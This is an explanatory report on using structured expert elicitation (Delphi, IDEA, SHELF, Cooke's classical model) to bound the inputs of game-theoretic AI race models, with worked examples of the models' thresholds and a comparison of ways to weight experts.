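# Structured expert elicitation for bounding the inputs of AI race models

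## What are AI race models, and why ask experts for their inputs?

An AI race model is a formal game in which rival AI developers, which may be companies or states, choose between speed and safety. Their choices determine who wins and how likely a catastrophe is. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts use these models to study whether competition pushes developers to take risks they would all rather avoid, and which rules or treaties might slow them down.

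A race model needs numerical inputs, or parameters, before it can produce results. The four that matter most are what winning is worth, how long a lead lasts, how far safety effort lowers the risk, and how much risk a rival will accept. Nobody can look these numbers up. One way to obtain them is structured expert elicitation, which means questioning experts by a fixed, documented procedure to get numerical judgements with stated uncertainty.

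### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about level in building a very powerful AI system. Each can spend a final year testing its system for dangerous behaviour, or skip the tests and release it now. If both make the same choice, either may release first, but the chance of a disaster that ruins both is larger if they skip the tests than if they run them. If only one skips the tests, it releases its system a year ahead of the other.

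What A should do depends partly on the first-mover premium, which is how much more a company gains by arriving first than second. If arriving second is worth nearly as much, A loses little by testing. A's choice also depends on the persistence of a lead, or how long the leader stays ahead. A one-year head start for B is worth less if A could copy B's system in two months. A also needs to know how much the tests reduce the danger, and it has to guess B's risk tolerance, the highest probability of catastrophe B would accept to win. If skipping the tests carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, B may well skip them if its limit is 20 percent, but won't if its limit is below 1 percent.

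If the premium is large and the lead is durable, both companies may skip the tests, even though each would have the same odds of winning and face less danger if both tested. If the premium is made small enough and nothing else changes, both companies test.

Published models differ in who the players are and what they choose. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three companies decide how much computing power to put into making AI more capable. On Gan's numbers, the racing companies need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a rule binding all three would stretch this to 69 months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. Each state ends up with a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that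 ruins both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) starts from an agreement between states not to race, and one of its inputs is the probability that the first state to cheat wins. That probability stays near one half if the other side notices quickly, but may be much higher if the cheater has time to build a lead.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that an AI race is under way, though it grants that political rhetoric has moved in that direction. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable human work.) A race model can still be useful to someone who shares that doubt, because it shows what would follow if rivals had certain incentives, and whether they have those incentives is a question about the model's inputs.

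### Why the inputs cannot come from data

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, observes that models of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked this way because the events have not happened. Nobody has won an AI race either, so there is no record of the prize or of how long the winner kept its lead.

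Laboratory games fill only part of the gap. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a race in which unsafe moves raised their own risk of a setback, up to a maximum set by the experimenters. This design can show how people respond to a given danger, but not how large the danger is outside the laboratory, because the experimenters chose it. The experimenters also measured players' attitudes to risk and concluded that these alone did not explain unsafe play. Players also reacted to what their opponent did and to the fear of falling behind, so even a good estimate of B's risk tolerance would not be enough to predict what B will do.

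The other difficulty is that some inputs are beliefs held by decision-makers, which more data would not resolve. RAND, the US policy research organisation, has a model of the race to AGI in which the choice to accelerate depends on the *perceived* benefits of being first and the *perceived* risks. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes another model, which assumes that firms believe being first is enormously valuable. Roussel and colleagues hold that states act on the harm they think losing control of AI would cause, whatever the true harm may be. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1976 that many conflicts grow more out of how leaders perceive a situation than out of the situation itself.

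A single input, such as "the value of winning", can therefore stand for two quantities. The actual value of a lead determines how badly the loser fares, but how hard companies or governments race depends on how valuable their leaders think it is. An engineer might be able to estimate the actual value but have no idea about the perceived one, which a former diplomat might estimate better. Anyone who asks experts about this input has to tell them which of the two to estimate.

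### What separates elicitation from a poll or a guess

Most race modellers choose their own numbers. Gan, for example, took a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, and assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. Gan describes these figures as illustrative, not as estimates. This is a fair way to explore a mechanism, but readers can't tell from it whether 75 percent is high, low or about right.

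Roussel and colleagues went further and cited surveys to support an input. They gave a racing state a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, citing median forecasts of about 5 percent for human extinction and an older survey in which respondents gave a 31 percent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. However, the surveys covered the effects of advanced AI in general, not a state that races with ordinary safety measures. Roussel and colleagues also state no rule for getting from those figures to 15 percent, so the number is still their judgement, though a better informed one.

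A poll usually asks many people a short question once and reports the distribution of their answers. Respondents may interpret the question differently, and small changes in wording can shift the result substantially. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a large survey of AI researchers. The median year was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stayed the same, framing could shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

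The organisers of an elicitation try to control these things through a protocol, a fixed procedure that sets who is asked, what they are asked, in what order, with what discussion, and how the answers are combined. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) held a workshop for *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The organisers defined one event precisely: that a project led by the US government would be first to a specified level of advanced AI, given that the United States got there first by 2035. Participants saw evidence on who had developed earlier technologies, such as the computer and the atomic bomb, and then gave probabilities with ranges around them. The average probability was 34 percent, which is probably all a poll would have reported, and the average 90 percent interval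 ran from 11 to 61 percent.

Structured elicitation cannot create knowledge that the experts lack. Jackson and colleagues recommend an experienced facilitator to limit cognitive biases, but they warn that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. They also warn that modellers may rely on elicitation to make up for poor measurement. That danger is real for race models, because three of the four inputs concern a contest that no one has finished.

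### Best estimates, distributions and bounds

Experts can express what they believe about an uncertain quantity as a single best estimate or as a probability distribution. A standard example from climate research is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a best estimate of 3°C. That number alone doesn't show how wrong it might be, whereas a probability distribution would show how likely the experts think each range of values is.

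A range gives a lower and an upper value, with a stated probability that the truth lies between them. The IPCC's "likely" range for climate sensitivity is 2.5 to 4.0°C, with a probability of 66 percent. That leaves about one chance in three that the truth falls outside the range, so planners can't treat 4.0°C as the worst case. Bounds meant only to exclude implausible values must be much wider, with a stated probability nearer 98 percent, and the expert who gives them makes no claim about which values inside are more likely.

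The spread of answers across a panel measures how much the experts differ from one another, not how uncertain each of them is. Cai cites a survey on the social discount rate, the rate at which an economic model marks down future benefits. The median answer was 2 percent and the standard deviation was 1.62 percentage points, but each respondent could have been quite sure of their own answer.

Bounds are most attractive under deep uncertainty, when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Jackson and colleagues describe catastrophic AI risk in similar terms, with experts disputing both the structure of the scenarios and the key numbers in them. If organisers press such a group for one agreed distribution, they will get a compromise that few members believe, but the members may still agree on which values to rule out.

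Bounds on an input can be enough to settle a decision. Suppose one expert thinks second place in the race between A and B is worth 80 percent of first place, and another says 30 percent. If testing is A's better choice at every value from 30 to 80 percent, their disagreement doesn't affect A's decision. If A's better choice changes at 60 percent, the disagreement matters, and the modeller knows which number to investigate. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to use AGI forecasts to lay out plausible and consequential scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. However, honest bounds may be so wide that the model supports no conclusion, and they offer no protection if the game itself is wrong.

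### Where the method comes from

RAND researchers developed the first well-known protocol, the Delphi method, in the early 1950s. In its first use, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked a small group of experts to estimate, from a Soviet planner's viewpoint, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered separately over several rounds, and the researchers passed information back to them between rounds.

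Expert judgement became an input to larger models in nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures and assigned a probability to each. Many of those failures were too rare to estimate their probabilities from past events, so for a later study of five American plants the Commission asked formal panels of experts about such failures. Climate researchers also adopted the practice. In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 climate scientists, who gave probability distributions for quantities including climate sensitivity.

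The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project brought the idea to AI. Its members were building a large probabilistic diagram of the hypotheses behind arguments about AI catastrophe, and in 2021 they set out a plan to elicit the information it needed from experts. Participants would first sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices aloud, to show whether two experts meant the same thing by the same word. The project would elicit probability distributions later. At that point, the members had tried these methods only among themselves. Their model also covered AI risk in general, so even a completed elicitation would not have supplied every input a race model needs.

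### What experts have and have not been asked

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked experts about all four inputs of a race model under a full protocol. The IAPS workshop used a full protocol, but its question about government-led projects did not concern any of the four inputs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closer, using a three-round Delphi with 272 experts. It covered 24 risks, including competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this competition within five years at about 17 percent, or 7 percent if organisations and governments took pragmatic measures. These estimates bear on how much safety effort lowers risk, but they concern society's efforts as a whole, not one developer's tests.

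Other studies have asked about quantities close to these inputs, but without such a protocol. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership. The answers describe the respondents' own limits, not those of a rival government. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts how the most advanced AI capabilities will be distributed by 2035. That is related to how long a lead persists, but a modeller could not work out from the answers how many months one lasts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and practised forecasters estimated the chance of AI-driven disasters in 2026, in many cases under different assumptions about how fast AI progresses. Safety effort is a separate input, and a modeller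 can learn little about it from forecasts that vary only the speed of progress.

Combining answers from these studies would not make up for the missing one, because the inputs are probably correlated. An expert who expects a lead to last for decades will tend to put a high value on winning, and may expect rivals to take larger risks to win. The four inputs form six pairs, any of which could be correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they find rarely justified. To measure the correlations instead, organisers would have to put all four questions to the same people.

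## Which inputs decide what a race model says?

In most race models, whether developers race depends on one or two inequalities, and an input matters only if it appears in them. Some inputs cancel out and others matter only as ratios, so an expert who can't put a dollar value on winning may still be able to give a useful estimate.

### Two countries that choose once

RAND's model is simple enough to work through by hand. As Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explain in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The model needs four numbers:

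- A is what a country gains by developing AGI first.
- B is what it gains if its rival comes first and it adopts the technology later. (A and B are payoffs here, not the two companies of the earlier example.)
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5, the chance each country has when both choose the same pace.
- c is the damage that each country suffers if either one accelerates.

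Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that does the same expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates instead, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that acceleration pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by what winning adds, and the right side is the damage.

If the rival accelerates, the damage happens whatever the country does, so c doesn't affect which choice is better. Matching the rival is always better because it raises the chance of winning from x to 0.5.

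When the inequality holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off by c if neither did. When c is larger than the left side, they are in a coordination game, where each country does best by matching the other. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both possible, and either is stable once both countries expect it. In this model, even a very large c makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each country still needs some assurance that the other is holding back.

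That result depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the risk created by the first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might. If it added more than (0.5 − x)(A − B), caution would be the better choice even against a rival that accelerates.

### From a range of inputs to a range of conclusions

Suppose A − B is 100, in any unit, and experts put x between 0.2 and 0.4 and c between 5 and 40. The left side of the inequality is then between 10 and 30. The experts' ranges therefore allow both games, because at every x in the range the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if c is 5 and a coordination game if c is 40.

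Of the input combinations within the bounds, 43 percent give a prisoner's dilemma, but this is the probability of one only if all combinations are equally likely. The bounds don't establish that, so the modeller would have to assume it.

Dividing both sides by A − B gives 0.5 − x > c/(A − B), so the experts don't need to estimate A, B and c separately. They can estimate x, the chance that a cautious country wins anyway, and the ratio of the damage from acceleration to the gap between first and second place. It may still help to split the damage into a probability and a severity, because c is best read as an average and the people who can judge the probability may know little about the severity. For example, a 10 percent chance of losing 200 and a 1 percent chance of losing 2,000 both give a c of 20.

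More inputs return if AGI takes many rounds to arrive. In a second version of the model, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until someone succeeds. Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Each round without AGI pays an interim return, which is C to each country if both are cautious and F to a country that accelerates alone. Mutual caution is then stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

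Suppose the term in square brackets is 10, which would mean a prisoner's dilemma in the one-shot game. If p is 0.5, caution holds only if its payoff per round is 10 higher than that of acceleration. If p is 0.9, the payoff need be only about 1.1 higher. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive therefore become an input. A distant date makes restraint easier, but only if caution has the higher payoff until AGI arrives.

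Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also models the United States and China, but starts from a game in which both sides sabotage each other. Repeated play intensifies competition in this game, while cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Better estimates of x or c would not reconcile the two papers' results on repeated play, because their games have different structures.

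### When the two countries see different risks

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, and they list differing perceptions as future work. This assumption can change the model's prediction. Suppose x is 0.3, so the threshold for c/(A − B) is 0.2. One government thinks the damage from acceleration would be 35 percent of the gap between first and second place, and the other thinks 10 percent. The average is 22.5 percent, which is above the threshold and suggests a coordination game. But the less worried government will accelerate whatever its rival does, and the more worried one then does best to accelerate too.

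Experts have to estimate each government's view separately, because in this model the view of the less worried government decides whether restraint is possible. Averaging the two views would give the wrong answer. Beliefs about a rival's progress matter too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that a country that overestimates its rival's capability may put too much into speed and so raise the risk.

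### Two firms that can change speed

Governments and companies keep adjusting their pace rather than choosing it once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm at full speed adds one unit of capability per unit of time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1 and which neither firm can change. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike and permanently end their profits.

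Two more inputs, α and β, describe how capability affects profits. Each unit of a firm's own capability multiplies its profit by e^α, and each unit of its rival's capability divides it by e^β. With α = 2 and β = 1, those factors are about 7.4 and 2.7. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms gain when they advance together.

They then compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, two firms that are level at the safety threshold advance only as fast as safety does, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a leader may wait for it. They mainly study Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms respond only to current capabilities and the current safety threshold, and neither can gain by deviating, whatever the current position.

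If the hazard above the threshold is constant, two cutoffs determine whether racing, permanent pacing, or both can last. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. When it is above (1 − g)α, only permanent pacing is. Between the cutoffs, both are.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a future in which both firms race with one in which both pace. When both race, each gains 1 − g more units of capability per unit of time, which raises the growth rate of its profit by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, the firms prefer to race. The upper cutoff applies to a leader at the safety threshold whose rival will never slow down. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival advances at the same speed either way, so this cutoff does not depend on β.

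Now take a hazard of 0.3, which means about a 26 percent chance of disaster over one unit of time, with α = 2 and β = 1. Only racing is an equilibrium if g is below 0.7, both patterns are from 0.7 to 0.85, and only pacing is above 0.85. The boundaries move with the hazard:

| Hazard | Only racing | Both possible | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | g below 0.8 | g from 0.8 to 0.9 | g above 0.9 |
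| 0.3 | g below 0.7 | g from 0.7 to 0.85 | g above 0.85 |
| 0.4 | g below 0.6 | g from 0.6 to 0.8 | g above 0.8 |

If experts put the hazard between 0.2 and 0.4 and g between 0.65 and 0.85, all three conclusions would still be possible. Those ranges look fairly narrow, and experts would need some confidence to give them.

As in the RAND model, ratios are enough, because the cutoffs depend only on g, β/α and the hazard divided by α. While the hazard is constant, the cutoffs don't depend on the rate at which firms discount future profits. If the hazard grows as capability runs further ahead of safety, patient firms give more weight to the higher hazard later in the race, so the modeller also needs the discount rate.

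In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger β lowers the first cutoff and makes lasting restraint easier. Each firm sees the other's progress at once, so a firm that abandons restraint can't build a lead, and a larger β only reduces what the two gain by racing together. In the RAND model, by contrast, a bigger gap between first and second place favours racing.

This changes if firms can hide their newest systems. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a system and deploying it, during which a cheating firm can pull ahead undetected. With g = 0.75 and the hazard of 0.3, both patterns are possible without a lag. At a discount rate of 3, the value used in their illustrations, their formula implies that pacing remains possible only if the lag is at most about 0.1 units of time, or roughly five weeks if one unit is a year. An expert on monitoring could therefore be as useful here as an expert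 on safety.

### What other models need

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In it, several teams each choose a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Each team also has a random capability between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest value of capability minus precaution wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

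If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, n teams take full precautions when μ is at least e × n. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n). With two teams and μ = 1, that probability is 50 percent if enmity (e) is 1 and zero if it is 0.5. Anyone can count the teams, so experts would need to supply only the ratio μ/e.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team values winning over a rival's safe success, and it is also the highest probability of disaster the team would accept in order to win. Winning with a probability q of disaster is worth 1 − q to the team, and a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, so the team will accept any q up to e.

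In Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), developers copy whoever is doing well. Those who ignore safety work s times as fast, but have a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out their winnings. If the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, everyone is better off with all developers being safe when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, but copying leads developers to be safe only when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). Regulation helps when p_r is between these thresholds, which are 0.33 and 0.78 if unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and 0.67 and 0.89 if they are three times as fast. With a setback risk of 0.5, regulation therefore helps in the first case, but in the second the risk is below both thresholds, and fast, unsafe work is better for everyone in the model. The exact size of such a large prize doesn't affect these results, so experts could concentrate on estimating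 speed and setback risk.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. The inputs include the number of firms and the resources each one has. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In UChicago Harris's account, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Whether giving each firm more resources raises or lowers the risk also depends on whether the market is above the critical size. A regulator who wants to restrict computing power therefore needs to know whether the industry is above or below that size, because in one of those cases the restriction would raise the risk.

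Other models give a probability instead of a yes or no. In Gan's model, a number called contest sensitivity sets how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning. At the baseline value, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Halving the sensitivity lowers that multiplier to about 1.6 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling it raises the multiplier to about 6, but the probability rises only to 81 percent, because by then the companies are putting all their computing power into research except the 5 percent reserved for safety. A larger multiplier would change nothing, so experts would help Gan's model most by giving a good lower bound on the sensitivity.

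The 15 percent risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assign to a racing state also matters a good deal. For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race, at the lower level of technological uncertainty they chart, their formulas imply that a mutual pause can hold if losing control of AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. That threshold would be 2.9 at a racing risk of 5 percent and 0.6 at 30 percent.

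A higher racing risk makes it harder for a state to pause alone. The cost needed for a state to pause while its rival races rises from 5.2 at a 5 percent risk to about 21 at 30 percent. In this model, the same number sets both the danger of racing and the speed advantage it gives. An expert who estimated only the danger would also change the speed advantage, probably without knowing it.

### Matching the symbols to questions

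The table sets each model's symbols against the four quantities that experts could be asked about.

| Model | What winning is worth | How long a lead lasts | How far safety effort lowers risk | How much risk a rival will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | A − B | Part of A − B | c, the damage that mutual caution avoids | Follows from A − B and x |
| Fudenberg and Koh | α and β | Follows from the firms' speeds | g and the hazard | Follows from α, β and g |
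| Armstrong and colleagues | e | Part of e | s, with a disaster probability of 1 − s | e |
| Han and colleagues | B, the final prize, and b, the income per round | Part of B | p_r, the setback risk that safe developers avoid | No input; developers copy success |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Value of reaching AGI first | Part of that value | Resources spent on safety | Follows from the other inputs |
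| Gan | π, the prize's share of industry value | Partly κ, the contest sensitivity | σ, what a month of safety research adds | Follows from the other inputs |
| Roussel and colleagues | W, the winner's advantage | Part of W | s, with a racing risk of 1 − s | W/(1 + C), where C is the cost of losing control |

Race models rarely treat the persistence of a lead as a separate input and usually include it in the value of winning. If the leader earns 10 a month more than its rival until the rival catches up, a two-month lead is worth 20 and a two-year lead 240. Organisers should probably still ask experts about persistence, since a number of months is easier to picture than a payoff. They then have to convert the answer into a premium for winning, and they should not count persistence twice.

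Most of the models don't treat risk tolerance as a separate input either, but derive it from the payoffs, assuming that decision-makers weigh gains against losses consistently. Experts' direct estimates of a rival's tolerance are still useful as a check. Suppose experts' answers about payoffs imply that a government would accept a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, but the same experts say it would never accept more than 5 percent. Then either the payoff estimates are wrong or the government does not decide in the way the model assumes.

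The symbols are easy to confuse because the models use the same letters for different quantities. Abraham and colleagues use c for shared damage, Han and colleagues use it for the cost of working safely, and Armstrong and colleagues use it for a team's capability. In two of the models s means safety, and in another it means speed. Roussel and colleagues use W for the winner's advantage, while Han and colleagues use it for the number of rounds in the race.

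Ordinary words also change meaning between models. Each team chooses its own "safety" in *Racing to the Precipice*, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model safety advances at a speed no firm controls. "Risk" can mean a developer's own setback or a disaster for everyone. If a modeller used the 15 percent from Roussel and colleagues as the setback risk in Han and colleagues' model, with unsafe developers 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development would come out as best for all. That result would be absurd, because the 15 percent refers to a shared catastrophe. Organisers should describe the event they mean to the experts without showing them the model's symbols.

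### Thresholds before questions

This suggests that the modeller should first find the thresholds, then use existing estimates to set rough bounds on the inputs, and finally ask the experts about the inputs whose ranges cross a threshold.

In the RAND example, the organisers should start with c. Learning x exactly would reduce the threshold for c to a single number between 10 and 30. That would not settle the matter, because the experts' range for c, from 5 to 40, would still include values on both sides of the threshold. Learning c exactly would settle it if c turned out to be below 10 or above 30. The organisers should turn to x only if the new range for c still overlaps the range from 10 to 30.

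Sometimes this exercise shows that the original questions are no longer worth asking. If experts agreed that the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model was between 0.3 and 0.35 and g was between 0.75 and 0.8, then with α = 2 and β = 1, both racing and pacing would be possible across the whole range. Narrowing either estimate further wouldn't settle which one occurs. That would depend on what each firm expects the other to do and how soon it would notice a rival speeding up, so the experts should spend their remaining time on those questions.

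An input that has no effect in one model may be decisive in another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the cost of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that governs when they deploy. A larger catastrophe therefore deters nobody in that model, and an expert's estimate of its size would not be useful. In the RAND model, the same estimate can determine whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Organisers who don't know which game is right should keep an input on the list if it crosses a threshold in any model they take seriously. When there are many uncertain inputs, modellers have to search the combinations by computer.

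## How should the experts be questioned?

Once organisers know which inputs matter, they choose a protocol for asking about them. The best-known are Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model. In all four, experts first answer alone. The protocols differ in what experts then learn about each other's answers and in how organisers reach a final figure.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Suppose the input is how long a lead lasts, and the organisers ask experts how many months the first company to automate AI research would stay ahead of its nearest rival.

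In a Delphi study, each expert reads a briefing and sends in an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary showing where the experts agree, where they differ and how the outliers explain their answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and this repeats until the answers settle or a preset number of rounds is complete. Nobody has to meet, so Delphi can handle very large panels, such as the 272 experts questioned by Saeri and colleagues. But it is slow and can be expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Convergence can also mislead, because an expert who moves towards the group may have learned something or may just be tired of disagreeing.

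The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi in which experts make private estimates, hold a live discussion, and then make a second round of private estimates. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, which applies the method to managing natural resources, describes its four-step question. In the example, each expert would give the lowest plausible number of months, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the true number lies between the two bounds.

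Because experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges aren't directly comparable. Organisers commonly solve this by stretching or shrinking each range around the best guess. If an expert estimates a lead of 3 to 12 months, with a best guess of 6 and 60 percent confidence, the organisers can multiply both distances from 6 by 90/60 to get a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 15 months. This assumes that a range's width grows in proportion to its confidence level, which may understate the chance of a very long lead.

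In *Structured Expert Judgment*, Anca Hanea, who helped to develop IDEA, explains its design to Vorbach. Experts consider the extremes first, because starting with a best guess tends to anchor them and make their ranges too narrow. They answer the first round privately, which commits them to their own reasoning, so it takes a good argument to change their minds. The facilitator then shows everyone's numbers without names. The second round is also private, so someone who agreed with their boss in discussion can still give a different answer. The organisers combine the final answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus. Hanea acknowledges that the developers cannot prove that these measures reduce bias.

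SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, ends with a single distribution that the whole group accepts. *Dietary reference values for sodium* describes how each expert first draws up a probability distribution privately, and the group then discusses the results with a facilitator. In *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, the facilitator told the experts to judge what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion, rather than look for an average or a compromise. If half the group expects a lead of three months and half expects three years, the average is about 20 months, which nobody believes. An impartial observer might instead think that both a short and a long lead are quite likely.

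The European Food Safety Authority recommends at most six to eight experts for this protocol. A small group can examine the evidence closely, but a senior member may dominate it. The final distribution hides any remaining disagreement unless the organisers also publish the private answers.

Organisers often change these protocols. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* reviewed studies of how long patients survive and found that every team citing a standard protocol had needed to modify it significantly. Readers therefore need a record of what the organisers did as well as the name of the protocol.

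### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions. As *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* explains, the analysts know the answers to these questions but the experts don't. Experts usually give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each question. The true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5 percent of the time and above the 95th percentile another 5 percent of the time.

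Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten calibration questions. The table shows where the true answers fell in relation to their percentiles.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, let N be the number of questions, sᵢ the share of true answers in each band and pᵢ the expected share. Analysts work out

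2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Ana's result is 0.9, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. Ben's is 6.2, which gives 0.10.

The information score is higher when an expert's distribution is more concentrated. Suppose the analysts treat 0 to 100 months as the background range for a question. Ana's percentiles are 20, 40 and 70 months, and Ben's are 30, 40 and 55. If rᵢ is the share of the background range that lies in each band, the score is

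Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

which is 0.39 for Ana and 0.97 for Ben. Analysts average this over many questions, but assume here that the averages are the same.

Each expert's combined score is the product of the two scores, as *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* confirms. Ana's is 0.32 and Ben's is 0.10, so Ana gets 77 percent of the weight and Ben gets 23 percent. Ben's narrower ranges raise his score, but not enough to make up for missing the truth four times in ten. Analysts can also set a cut-off for the calibration score and give no weight to experts below it.

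The weights can depend heavily on one question. If one of the true answers between Ben's 50th and 95th percentiles had been above the 95th instead, his calibration score would have been about 0.01 and his weight 4 percent. A cut-off of 0.05 would then have excluded him. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

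### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. However, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, Cooke and Goossens judged the results by Cooke's own combined score, and on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Both choices favored performance weights, so the result is weak evidence of how well those weights work on new questions.

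A World Health Organization (WHO) elicitation on foodborne disease had a less lopsided result. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that performance weights had the higher combined score in 62 percent of its 112 panels. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated, but performance weights gave more informative distributions. For a race modeller who wants bounds, a somewhat wide range is usually safer than a narrow one that misses the truth.

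It is fairer to test the weights on questions that were not used to set them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) did this in a simulation with eight experts, 20 calibration questions and 40 new ones. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the error by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. When the analysts chose the cut-off that maximised the pooled score, one or two experts received nearly all the weight and the advantage almost disappeared. The simulation assumed that experts were as skilled on the new questions as on the old ones, which may not be true of real experts.

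Results from real forecasts are mixed. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) tested another form of performance weighting on forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. For deaths, the result depended on how the researchers handled missing forecasts. With one approach, performance weights improved the combined forecasts of computer models but worsened those of human forecasters. With another, they did the opposite. For cases, the two kinds of weights performed about equally well.

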